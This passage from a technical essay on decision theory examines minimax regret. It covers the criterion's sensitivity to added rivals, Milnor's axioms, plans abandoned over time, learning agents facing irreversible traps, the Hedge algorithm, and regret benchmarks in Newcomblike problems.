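| A | 0, 10 | 6, 0 | **6** | 6, 10 | **10** |
| B | 6, 5 | 0, 5 | **5** | 0, 15 | **15** |
| C | −10, 20 | | | 16, 0 | **16** |

Without C, minimax regret picks B, because B's shortfall in problem 2 is smaller than A's in problem 1. Adding C raises the benchmark in problem 2 from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to the regret of both A and B there. Problem 2 now matters most, and A does better in it than B. Minimax regret therefore switches to A, although C itself has the largest regret of the three. Maximin and an equally weighted average both pick B with or without C.

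The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The condition matters for decision procedures because there is no natural list of procedures to compare. When we compared only the causal and evidential rows of the first table, their largest regrets were 979 and 85, so the evidential row ranked higher. If we add the updateless row, the benchmark in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem rises from 11 to 990. The causal and evidential rows then tie with a largest regret of 979 each, although neither theory has changed.

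*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example in which the added option is a gamble. A delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back yields 0 in either case, and checking the box yields 5,001 or −4,999, respectively. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999, so the robot checks. Adding a gamble that yields 20,000 if one is broken and −20,000 if ten are would raise the maximum regret of checking to 14,999 and leave that of continuing at 10,000. The robot would then continue, even though it wouldn't take the gamble.

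Anderson and Zachary prove a general result. If a procedure is strictly better than everything else on the list in at least one problem, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable rival. To help A, for example, they could do the following:

1. In the problem where A is best, let the new rival pay more than A by some amount d. A's regret there is now d, and everyone else's is more than d.
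2. Make d larger than A's regret in any other problem, so that A's largest regret is exactly d.
3. In another problem, let the new rival pay so little that its own regret there is more than d.

C does this for A, with d equal to 10. If firms propose the projects that a planner chooses among, a firm could use the same trick to promote its favourite project. The trick may fail if the planner measures regret against the median payoff in each problem instead of the best payoff, because one extreme payoff hardly moves a median.

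Chernoff's objection also fails if, for each problem, the list already includes a procedure that earns the most possible, because adding a rival then can't raise the benchmark. Someone who compares all possible procedures therefore avoids the objection, but has to say which procedures are possible.

Minimax regret may not give an order of preference. Between two procedures, it picks the one with the largest lead over the other in any single problem. Suppose that in three problems X scores 0, 1 and 2, Y scores 1, 2 and 0, and Z scores 2, 0 and 1. X leads Y by 2 in the last problem and trails by 1 in the others, so minimax regret picks X over Y. In the same way, it picks Y over Z and Z over X. In *Choice Structures in Games*, Galeazzi and Marti (2023) therefore describe people who minimise regret by what they would choose from each list of options, because no single ranking would capture those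 choices.

### Does it matter that rivals affect the choice?

Manski's reply to Chernoff draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that conditions like this one are not enough to evaluate a criterion, because the context of the decision matters. Manski asks whether violating the condition harms the decision maker, and argues that it never leads to a dominated choice. If another procedure on the list dominated the minimax-regret choice, its regret would be no larger in any problem, so its maximum regret would be no larger either. The minimax-regret choice then could not be the only procedure with the smallest maximum regret. When several procedures tie, at least one is generally undominated.

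So choosing A isn't a blunder once C is on the list, because B doesn't dominate A. This is only a modest assurance, though, because no policy dominates another on the large problem classes that Leike and Hutter studied, so every choice there passes Manski's test.

The assurance also covers only procedures that are on the list. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three options have these costs in three scenarios:

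- x costs 4, 3 and 3.
- y costs 0, 5 and 2.
- z costs 5, 0 and 0.

Under minimax regret, the planner chooses x, whose largest regret is 4. But choosing between y and z by a coin toss gives average losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, which is lower than x's loss in each. To avoid choosing x, the planner has to include the coin toss among the options.

Someone who still finds the influence of rivals unacceptable, but wants to judge by regret alone, has to accept weights. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise a continuous function of the regrets, where more regret never counts as better. They prove that if there are at least three options and rivals have no influence, any such rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

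The proof uses the fact that improving a third option in one scenario adds the same amount to the regret of the other two there. If this never changes which of the two ranks higher, the rule must trade regret in one scenario against regret in another at the same rate at every level of regret. Such a rule ranks options by a weighted sum of their regrets, and weights that add up to 1 are probabilities. Repairing minimax regret in this way therefore brings back a distribution over problems, which the criterion was meant to do without.

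### What each criterion gives up

The mathematician John Milnor compared the criteria in *Games Against Nature* (1951; also published as a book chapter in 1954). He listed conditions that a good criterion might satisfy and worked out which criterion each set of conditions leads to. Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate his conditions and prove a version of his results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Maximin and minimax regret share most of the conditions. For example, both rank one procedure above another if its payoff is higher in every problem, and neither ranks randomising between two equally good procedures below using either one. The table shows the conditions on which the three approaches differ.

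| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rival doesn't change how the others rank | Keeps | Keeps only for rivals that are nowhere the sole best | Keeps |
| Paying everyone the same bonus in one problem changes nothing | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Swapping the names of two problems changes nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps only with equal weights |
| Listing a problem twice changes nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up if the weights are always equal |

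Maximin fails the bonus condition. If both A and B yield an extra 10 in problem 1, A yields 10 in both problems, while B yields 16 in problem 1 and 5 in problem 2. Maximin therefore switches from B to A, although nothing the agent controls has changed. The bonus raises the benchmark by as much as the payoffs, so every regret stays the same.

The economists Takashi Hayashi, in 2008, and Jörg Stoye, in 2011, developed more general systems of conditions for regret. Hayashi's rule minimises the largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. Puppe and Schlag explain that this is ordinary minimax regret if the set contains every distribution, and that it maximises expected payoff if the set contains only one.

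Stoye replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with two weaker conditions. Under the first, a new option can't change the choice among options whose performance doesn't vary from problem to problem. Under the second, a new option can't change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in each problem. The second condition doesn't apply to C, because C is the only best procedure in problem 2. A further condition, which treats all problems alike, singles out plain minimax regret, in which the agent has no beliefs about which problems are more likely.

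Milnor's condition about listing a problem twice, which he called *column duplication*, addresses the earlier difficulty about counting problems. With equal weights, the result depended on whether Weatherson's coin games with prizes from 400 to 411 counted as one column or twelve. Under minimax regret, an exact copy of a column has the same regrets as the original, so adding it can't change the largest one. Near-copies make little difference. Adding the eleven other coin games raises the evidential agent's largest regret from 85 to about 88, which is its regret in the game with a prize of 411.

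The same condition explains why Milnor's approach doesn't lead to equal weights. A rule that treats all problems alike must give two problems half the weight each. If one of them is then listed twice, it gets two thirds of the weight, which can change the ranking. A rule that averages therefore can't both treat all listed problems alike and ignore duplicates. Minimax regret does both because it ranks each procedure only by its largest regret. The drawback is that adding one problem with large regrets can decide the outcome, however unusual that problem is.

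No known criterion meets every reasonable condition. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight desirable properties and noted that none of the commonly used criteria has all of them. Nordbrock proposed an iterated form of minimax regret, which has all eight only for certain kinds of decision problem.

### Payoffs on different scales

As in the coin game, changing the units of one problem can change the choice. If only A and B are on the list and every payoff in problem 2 doubles, A's largest regret becomes 6 and B's becomes 10, so minimax regret picks A instead of B. Doubling the payoffs in both problems would not change the choice.

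This is a serious difficulty if each problem has its own scoring system, as video games do, but it's less serious if the payoffs are all utilities of the same person. The standard theory measures utility by a person's choices between lotteries. If they are indifferent between getting X for certain and tossing a coin for Y or Z, then the utility of X is halfway between those of Y and Z. Since a lottery can offer prizes from different problems, one scale covers them all, and we can't double the payoffs of problem 2 alone.

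Even with a single scale, the argument from Milnor's conditions works only if the problems' ranges of possible payoffs overlap. Puppe and Schlag imagine a firm whose best possible result in a recession is worse than its worst possible result in a boom. The condition that treats all states alike then never applies, because no payoff can occur in both states and so their payoffs cannot be swapped. A rule that completely ignores the recession, or one that completely ignores the boom, also satisfies all the other conditions. The conditions therefore no longer single out minimax regret, and the same is true of maximin.

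Ratios avoid the problem of units. Computer scientists who study online algorithms, which must act before they have seen all their input, often divide an algorithm's result by the best possible result and look at the worst ratio. Without C on the list, A's ratios are 0/6 = 0 in problem 1 and 1 in problem 2, while B's are 1 in problem 1 and 5/10 = 0.5 in problem 2. B has the better worst ratio. Doubling the payoffs in problem 2 doesn't change this, because the best possible result doubles too.

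But ratios depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If every procedure gets the bonus of 10 in problem 1, A's worst ratio becomes 10/16, or about 0.63, while B's is still 0.5, so A ranks higher. Ratios suit quantities with a natural zero, such as running time, and make little sense for payoffs that can be negative, like C's.

One could also divide each regret by the gap between the best and worst payoffs on the list, so that every problem runs from 0 to 1. This removes the effect of units and bonuses. But with only two procedures on the list, the loser in any problem has a regret of exactly 1 there, whether it lost by a little or a lot, so A and B would tie. Adding a procedure that does very badly in a problem would also shrink the other regrets there, so very bad procedures can influence this measure as well as very good ones.

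### Plans that minimax regret later rejects

Minimax regret can pick a plan at the start and reject the rest of it later if the set of plans being compared changes. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show this with a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam will be either easy or hard, and she learns nothing before then about which it will be. The numbers below satisfy the conditions of their example.

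| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Largest regret on day 1 | Largest regret on day 2, after playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 | No longer available |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Play both days | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

On day 1, "play, then study" has the smallest maximum regret, so she plays. On day 2, she can no longer study on both days, so the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 10 to 5. With this lower benchmark, playing has a smaller maximum regret than studying, so she plays again and ends up with a plan she rejected the day before.

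This is the problem of irrelevant alternatives arising over time, and one solution is to keep including the lost option when calculating regret. If the student still measures her regret against studying on both days, then on day 2 studying has a maximum regret of 5 and playing has 7, so she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that this solution always works when the agent learns nothing new.

They also show that an agent who wants to keep to its plans has to remember the options it has lost. Two problems can be identical from the second step onwards but offer different options at the first step, and so have different best plans. An agent who considers only the remaining options must act the same way in both, so it will abandon its plan in at least one. The infra-Bayesian update rule uses a similar memory, since it counts payoffs in branches that an observation has ruled out. Some decision theorists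 object that it is irrational to care about options that are gone.

The student could instead predict her own behaviour. If she knows that she won't study tomorrow, she rules out "play, then study" and compares the other two plans, whose largest regrets are 8 and 7. She then plays on both days, this time as planned. Her choices are consistent, but her largest regret is 7, and it would have been 5 if she could have stuck to "play, then study".

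### When new evidence arrives

Remembering lost options is no longer enough if the agent learns something along the way. Halpern and Leung find that the agent's set of probability distributions must then meet a further condition. Roughly, the agent must be able to combine any belief in the set about what it will observe with any belief in the set about what follows from each observation. They say such conditions often fail in practice.

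Another question is how evidence should affect regret. If an agent updates each distribution in its set separately, it may learn nothing. One of the robot's distributions assigns probability 1 to exactly one cupcake being broken, and the other assigns probability 1 to exactly ten being broken. Neither probability changes when a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact.

In their paper on weighted sets, Halpern and Leung therefore give each distribution a weight that depends on how well it predicted the evidence, and multiply its regrets by that weight. The report had a 90% chance of being true if one cupcake was broken and about a 35% chance if ten were, so the second distribution's weight falls to about 0.39. The largest regret of continuing drops from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999, so the robot continues. With enough evidence, the weight concentrates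 on one distribution and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility maximisation. This method is suitable only if the chances that produce the evidence stay the same throughout.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a medical trial, originally Stoye's example, in which minimax regret gives strange advice. A coin toss decides which of two treatments each patient gets, and a hospital then chooses one treatment for everyone. The minimax regret rule gives the new treatment a point for each success with it and each failure with the old one. The old treatment gets a point for each of the reverse outcomes, and the rule recommends the treatment with more points. Suppose 99 of 100 patients recovered with the new treatment and 550 of 1,000 recovered with the old one. The new treatment has 99 + 450 = 549 points and the old one has 550 + 1 = 551, so the rule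 recommends the old treatment, although 99% recovered with the new one and 55% with the old one.

The rule is still the best by its own standard, because coin tosses almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. A rule that gives bad advice only in a trial like this loses almost nothing on average.

Smaller disagreements occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, who told a random half of 500 men in Saudi Arabia how many other men support women working outside the home. They then recorded whether each of the 500 signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 others. The points are 22 for giving the information and 24 against, so the minimax-regret rule withholds it. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups in which the rule withheld the information but a standard significance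 test favoured giving it. Most of these results were significant only at the 10% level. Because Lim and Park examined many overlapping subgroups, the count doesn't show how often the rule makes the wrong choice.

Lim and Park also ask what the hospital would have to believe for the rule's advice to make sense after the trial. The rule is the best response to a least favourable distribution, which is a distribution that makes the best procedure's expected regret as large as possible. Under every such distribution for this trial, the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. The trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

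The hospital can't solve this by applying minimax regret again after the trial. Almost any pair of success rates could have produced these results, however improbably, so the same worst cases are still possible.

### A version that keeps to its plan

In July 2026, Lim and Park proposed a *dynamically consistent* form of minimax regret, meaning that the agent still wants to follow its rule after seeing the data. It has two ingredients. One is a probability μ(z) for each possible set of data z. The other is a set Q(z) of distributions over the states of the world, which contains the beliefs that the agent would take seriously after seeing z. The criterion picks the rule δ that minimises

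the sum over z of μ(z) × (max over q in Q(z) of the expected regret of δ(z) under q).

Each possible set of data z has its own term in the sum. If the agent may use any rule, it minimises the sum by minimising each term separately, so the best action for z in the original plan is still the best action after the agent sees z. The probabilities μ(z) don't affect the agent's choices, as long as they are all positive.

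In the hospital's case, Q(z) could contain every distribution over differences within a confidence interval around the observed difference. If the interval runs from 40 to 48 points, the new treatment has no regret anywhere in it, so the hospital chooses that treatment. More generally, if the interval is symmetric, the hospital always chooses the treatment that did better in the trial, even if the interval includes zero. The men in the Saudi subgroup would get the information.

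Lim and Park prove that their criterion follows from Stoye's conditions for regret together with two more. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only for rules whose payoffs depend on the data alone. The other requires that the choice of what to do after one set of data not depend on what the rule would do after another. Anyone whose choices satisfy all these conditions acts as if they had a unique μ and a unique Q(z) for each z.

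The agent has to supply the sets Q(z), and it may act differently with another confidence level or kind of interval. It also gives up Savage's guarantee, because the rule that prefers the old treatment at 551 points to 549 minimizes the largest regret calculated before the trial. A hospital has a reason to adopt that rule if it can bind itself in advance, but a reason to drop it once it has seen the results. The two sides disagree about the Bomb case for much the same reason.

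## Does minimax regret survive diagonal problems and traps?

Dominance ignores the size of a loss, so a single diagonal problem is enough to stop one procedure from dominating another, whereas minimax regret takes the size into account. A procedure that loses one dollar on its own diagonal problem has a regret of one dollar there, which hardly matters if every rival has a larger regret somewhere. Minimax regret can therefore be useful even on a class full of diagonal problems, as long as some procedure keeps its regret small on all of them. Whether one can depends on whether mistakes do lasting damage and on which benchmark is used to measure regret.

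### One irreversible choice

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button, and its first press permanently fixes its rewards. In one environment, pressing left gives a reward of 1 at every step and pressing right gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell the two apart before it presses a button. As in Leike and Hutter's setting, a policy's value is its average reward weighted by step, so the best policy for each environment has a value of 1 there.

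A deterministic agent always presses the same button first, so its regret is 0 in one environment and 1, the highest possible, in the other. Minimax regret therefore ranks all deterministic agents equally here. An agent that presses left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p where left is good and p where right is good. The larger of the two is smallest when p = 1/2, which gives a regret of 1/2 in both environments.

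No procedure has a lower worst-case regret than flipping the coin, because an agent's regrets in the two environments always add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. If only one of k buttons is good, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 for ten buttons.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent risks disaster if it tries the action and may miss paradise if it doesn't.

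### A hidden code

Tossing a coin helps because the agent has only one press to guess, and it helps much less when the agent has to guess several in a row. For example, suppose an environment gives no reward for the first n steps. It then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent's first n presses matched a fixed code, and 0 forever otherwise. Each of the 2ⁿ possible codes defines one such environment.

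These are the locks that made maximin useless, with the reward spread over time. Regret was supposed to help with problems in which nobody can do well, but here a policy that happens to fit the code does very well in each environment. The regret follows in three steps:

1. Let the weight on each step be γ times the weight on the step before, with all the weights adding up to 1. The steps after the first n then have a total weight of γⁿ, so the best policy for any code has a value of γⁿ.
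2. For the first n steps, an agent sees no reward, whichever code is the right one. As with the locks, it therefore enters at least one code with probability 2⁻ⁿ or less. In that code's environment, its value is at most 2⁻ⁿγⁿ.
3. Its regret there is at least (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)γⁿ.

With γ = 0.99 and n = 6, the regret is at least 0.93. A code of length six gives the largest bound for this γ, because a longer code is harder to guess but also delays the reward. With γ = 0.999, the largest bound is 0.989, at length nine. Both bounds hold for every procedure, randomised or not.

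Regret is even higher when the environment gives rewards along the way. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 after each correct press and 0 forever after the first mistake, and the code is very long. A policy that fits the code has a value of 1. If the code is random, each press is right with probability 1/2 however the agent chooses, so the agent is still getting rewards after t presses with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Its average value is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. So every agent has a regret of about 0.99 for some code.

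An agent that ignores its observations and always presses buttons at random has regret no larger than this in any environment with two buttons. Its first t presses match those of the best policy with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and when they match, the agent earns the same reward as the best policy at step t. The random agent is therefore one of the best choices under minimax regret on the class of all computable environments.

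Every deterministic agent ranks below the random agent, even one that learns quickly wherever mistakes are harmless, because some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for a first press that the deterministic agent doesn't make. An agent that presses at random for twenty steps and only then starts to learn has a largest regret that is higher than the random agent's by less than a millionth. So minimax regret does rank some agents above others on this class, but it hardly distinguishes sensible agents from absurd ones.

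### Ways around traps

Heaven or Hell and the hidden codes both contain traps, which are low-payoff states from which the agent cannot recover. Researchers can still prove useful guarantees if they add assumptions, which Plaut and colleagues sort into three kinds: the agent can recover from every error, it knows enough to avoid disasters, or it can ask for help.

Most results assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved a regret bound for a version of Thompson sampling that acts on each sampled hypothesis for a while before drawing another. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent can get back to the position it would have been in without its mistakes. They call this assumption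 unavoidable.

When an agent can't recover from its earlier choices, it can build up regret over time even if it knows its environment, as Leike points out in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and 0 forever after, while the other gives 0 for ten steps and 1 forever after. An agent whose weights shrink by 10% per step and sum to 1 values the first option at 0.65 and the second at 0.35, so it takes the first. After T steps (T ≥ 10), its unweighted total reward is T − 20 lower than the second option's.

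Learning is also slow when the agent doesn't know which states it can reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an algorithm for environments with finitely many states, some of which may be unreachable. The algorithm's regret grows roughly like √T over T steps. The paper also proves that no algorithm can reach the much slower logarithmic growth without first losing a constant amount per step, for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem.

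The third kind of assumption is that the agent has a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let each round's payoff be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. An agent with a 0.1% risk per round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. Plaut and his colleagues proved that, in general, an agent either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, some algorithm's regret and rate of questions both shrink towards zero.

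The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards and may never see exactly the same situation twice. The agent assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, and asks the mentor only when a situation is unfamiliar. Its regret, measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, grows more slowly than the number of steps T, and so does its number of questions. The regret bound gets worse quickly as situations gain dimensions. It grows like T^(3/4) with one dimension and like T^(21/22) with ten, which for a million steps is about 530,000, ignoring constants.

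The agent no longer has to guess which button leads to heaven, but only because the mentor already knows. The mentor may also be mediocre, and then low regret means only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues report that Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for a finite set of hypotheses. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can come close to the best possible reward.

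### Acting well in the end

Another way to deal with traps is to judge only how well an agent eventually acts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a class, the value of its policy from the current step onwards converges to the best value available from there. An agent that has walked into a trap passes this test, because it can no longer do any better. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unfortunate but seemingly unavoidable.

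Even so, they proved that no policy passes the test on the class of all deterministic computable environments, provided that a computer can calculate the weights on the steps. With weights that shrink by 1% per step, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take an environment in which the "up" button always pays 1/2 and the "down" button always pays 0. The best policy always presses up and has a value of 1/2.
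2. A run of 29 presses of down uses up more than a quarter of the weight that remains when the run starts, so at that moment the agent's value is at most 3/8. An agent whose value converges to 1/2 must therefore stop making such runs after some step T.
3. Build a second environment that is identical until step T. After that, pressing down 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for the last of these presses and for every later press of down.
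4. The agent never makes such a run after step T, so it can't tell the two environments apart. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while an agent that keeps pressing down has a value of about 0.75.

To stop wasting presses, the agent has to stop exploring, and the second environment hides its reward where the agent has stopped looking.

Lattimore and Hutter also define a weaker test, which requires only that the average shortfall over time shrink to zero. Every computable deterministic policy fails this test on some diagonal problem. The environment runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action the policy would not take and 0 for the action it would take. The policy never gets any reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. This construction does not work against a policy that no computer can run, because no computable environment can simulate it. For weights that shrink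 at a constant rate, they describe an incomputable policy that passes the test, exploring in increasingly long but increasingly rare bursts. For certain other weights, they prove that no policy passes.

They leave open whether a randomised policy that a computer can run would pass. Randomising helps with a related test. Leike and colleagues proved that their agent's expected shortfall converges to zero in every environment of a countable class, with no assumption about recovery. By this test, too, an agent in a trap counts as doing as well as it can.

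### Predicting against an adversary

In repeated prediction, no mistake does lasting damage, and randomising is enough to keep regret small. In each of T rounds, an agent predicts whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. An adversary who knows the agent's procedure chooses the symbol. Regret is measured against the better of two constant predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1.

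If the agent is deterministic, the adversary can work out each prediction and choose the other symbol, so the agent never scores. In every round exactly one of the constant predictors scores, so the better one has at least T/2 points. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/2, or 5,000 for 10,000 rounds.

An algorithm called Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, does far better by randomising. It gives each constant predictor a weight of e^(η × score), where the score is the predictor's number of points so far and η is a small positive number. It then predicts each symbol with a probability equal to that predictor's share of the total weight. Its guarantee follows in four steps:

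1. Let pₜ be the probability that Hedge is right in round t. The constant predictor that is right in that round holds a share pₜ of the total weight, and its weight grows by a factor of e^η. The total weight therefore grows by a factor of 1 + pₜ(e^η − 1).
2. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this factor is at most ηpₜ + η²/8. The total weight starts at 2, so after T rounds its logarithm is at most ln 2 + η(p₁ + … + p_T) + η²T/8.
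3. The total weight is at least the weight of the better constant predictor, which is e^(ηG) if that predictor has G points. Its logarithm is therefore at least ηG. Combining this with step 2 and dividing by η gives G − (p₁ + … + p_T) ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8.
4. The left side is Hedge's expected regret. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln 2 / T), where it equals √((T ln 2)/2).

Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected regret is at most about 59, compared with at least 5,000 for any deterministic agent. This bound holds even if the adversary knows Hedge's code and probabilities, as long as it chooses each symbol before Hedge makes its random choice. An adversary that could see that choice first would keep Hedge at zero points, as it does a deterministic agent.

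If the adversary instead always chooses the symbol to which Hedge gives the lower probability, the symbols alternate. Hedge's expected score is then about 4,971 points, against 5,000 for each constant predictor, so its regret is only about 29, although it is wrong slightly more than half the time.

### What makes the guarantee possible

Hedge's guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent can recover from every mistake. A wrong prediction loses one point in 10,000, and the next round offers the same opportunity. Plaut and colleagues note that catastrophe is impossible in the standard setting, because it evaluates the agent and its benchmark on the same sequence of situations. If the first prediction determined the score for all 10,000 rounds, the problem would be Heaven or Hell again, and Hedge's opening coin toss would have an expected regret of 5,000.

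The other concession is a weak benchmark. Suppose the symbols alternate between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does. Each constant predictor is right half the time, so Hedge has almost no regret if it is also right half the time. But the rule "predict the opposite of the last symbol" is right in every round after the first.

The designer can add this rule to the list of predictors that Hedge weighs. With N predictors, the same argument gives a bound of √((T ln N)/2), which grows slowly as the list gets longer. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 for a thousand predictors and 263 for a million. But if the list contains all possible sequences of predictions, N is 2^T and the bound is about 5,887, which is worse than the 5,000 an agent gets by tossing a fair coin in every round.

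No agent does better than the coin against that benchmark. The adversary can always choose a symbol to which the agent gives a probability of 1/2 or less, so the agent expects at most 5,000 points, while the sequence that fits the symbols scores 10,000. Randomising therefore protects the agent only when the benchmark is a fairly short list of simple rules. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds also use a weaker benchmark, which is only what a true model guarantees.

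### Best act or best policy

Hedge's benchmark is what another predictor would have scored on the same symbols. This comparison makes sense if the symbols would have been the same whichever predictor was used. In a *policy-dependent environment*, which responds to the agent's rule for choosing and not only to its actions, the symbols might have been different.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of cautious self-driving cars. If a car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it as usual and it has fewer accidents. But if a type of car is known to be cautious, human drivers cut it off, so it loses time and some of the safety benefit.

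In Newcomb's problem, regret favours two-boxing if it is measured against the best act with the boxes' contents held fixed, and one-boxing if it is measured against the best policy. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing has a regret of $1,000 by the first measure, and two-boxing has a regret of $999,000 by the second.

Bell and colleagues found that many learning agents effectively use the best act as their standard. They studied agents that estimate each action's value from experience and increasingly take the one that looks best. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that no other action would have a higher expected payoff as long as the environment keeps responding to that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the chance that the opaque box is full equals the agent's probability of one-boxing. Whatever the chance that the box is full,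 two-boxing earns a little more, so an agent that settles at all ends up two-boxing, and the opaque box is empty.

The two benchmarks don't always conflict. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes where it expects the agent to be. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death can predict the agent's probabilities but not its coin toss, and surviving is worth 10. An agent that always picks the same city dies, while one that tosses a fair coin averages 5. Death is then equally likely to be in either city, so neither city would have been a better choice than the coin, and the coin has no regret by either benchmark.

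A third example from the same paper shows that an agent can have zero regret against the best act and still do badly. An agent takes action 1 with probability p. It receives a penalty of 100(p − 1/2)² whichever action it takes, and a bonus of 1 if it takes action 1. With the penalty held fixed, action 1 is always better, so the regret against the best act is 1 − p. An agent that always takes action 1 therefore has zero regret, but its payoff is −24. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505 and has an average payoff of about 0.50.

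### A threshold in the opaque box

In Skalse's problem from *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, a procedure X loses only about a dollar if it takes the opaque box very rarely, so randomising nearly solves the problem. Randomising helps much less if we change the rule so that the opaque box contains $2,000 when X takes it with a probability below 1/2, and nothing otherwise. As before, the transparent box contains $1,000 and the agent may take only one box.

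| X's probability of taking the opaque box | Opaque box | Average payoff | Best act, with the boxes fixed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.49 | $2,000 | $1,490 | $2,000 | $510 |
| 0.5 | Empty | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 1 | Empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When regret is measured against the best act, the smallest regret is $500, and only a probability of exactly 1/2 attains it. Minimax regret therefore prefers a procedure that earns $500 to one that earns $1,490. The first procedure has smaller regret only because it causes the opaque box to be empty, which lowers the benchmark from $2,000 to $1,000.

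The contents depend on X's probability whoever is choosing, so the best rival gets the payoff of the best act. Whatever probability X uses, some rival therefore earns at least $500 more than X in the problem built from X. With a threshold rule, every procedure, including randomised ones, has a diagonal problem in which its loss is substantial.

If the benchmark is the best policy instead, 0.49 is clearly better than 0.5, but there is no best policy. A probability of 0.499 earns $1,499 and 0.4999 earns $1,499.90. Payoffs can get arbitrarily close to $1,500 but never reach it. Bell and colleagues point out that an optimal policy always exists if the environment's response varies continuously with the agent's probabilities, but may not exist if the response jumps, as it does here at 1/2.

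They also suggest why jumps may be rare in practice. A predictor with an agent's code may be unable to extract the agent's exact probabilities, but it can run the code many times and count the agent's choices. Its response then varies continuously with those probabilities. Suppose the predictor runs X once and fills the opaque box if X takes the transparent one. The best policy takes the opaque box with probability 1/4 and averages $1,125. If the predictor runs X a hundred times and fills the opaque box if X takes that box in fewer than half of the runs, the best policy takes it about 40% of the time and averages about $1,380.

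Continuity ensures that a best policy exists, but regret against the best act still differs from regret against the best policy. In a single run, a procedure that takes the opaque box half the time finds it full half the time. Each box is then worth $1,000 on average, so the procedure has zero regret against the best act. But it earns $125 less on average than the best policy.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal agent could follow the best policy while still judging single acts. They start from the idea that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be the predictor's simulation rather than the real agent. If it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, its expected payoff is $499,500 higher from one-boxing than from two-boxing, because a simulated agent that one-boxes causes the predictor to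 fill the real box.

Suitable beliefs of this kind provably exist whenever the environment's response varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. If the response can jump, some problems have no reasonable beliefs of this kind that support the best policy. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in situations that never occur.

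### Policy regret

Computer scientists who study repeated choices found the same problem with their benchmark. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, note that standard regret compares the player with an impossible one, who takes other actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the real player's actions. They define *policy regret* as the difference between the player's loss and the loss it would have had by taking one action throughout, with the adversary reacting to that action.

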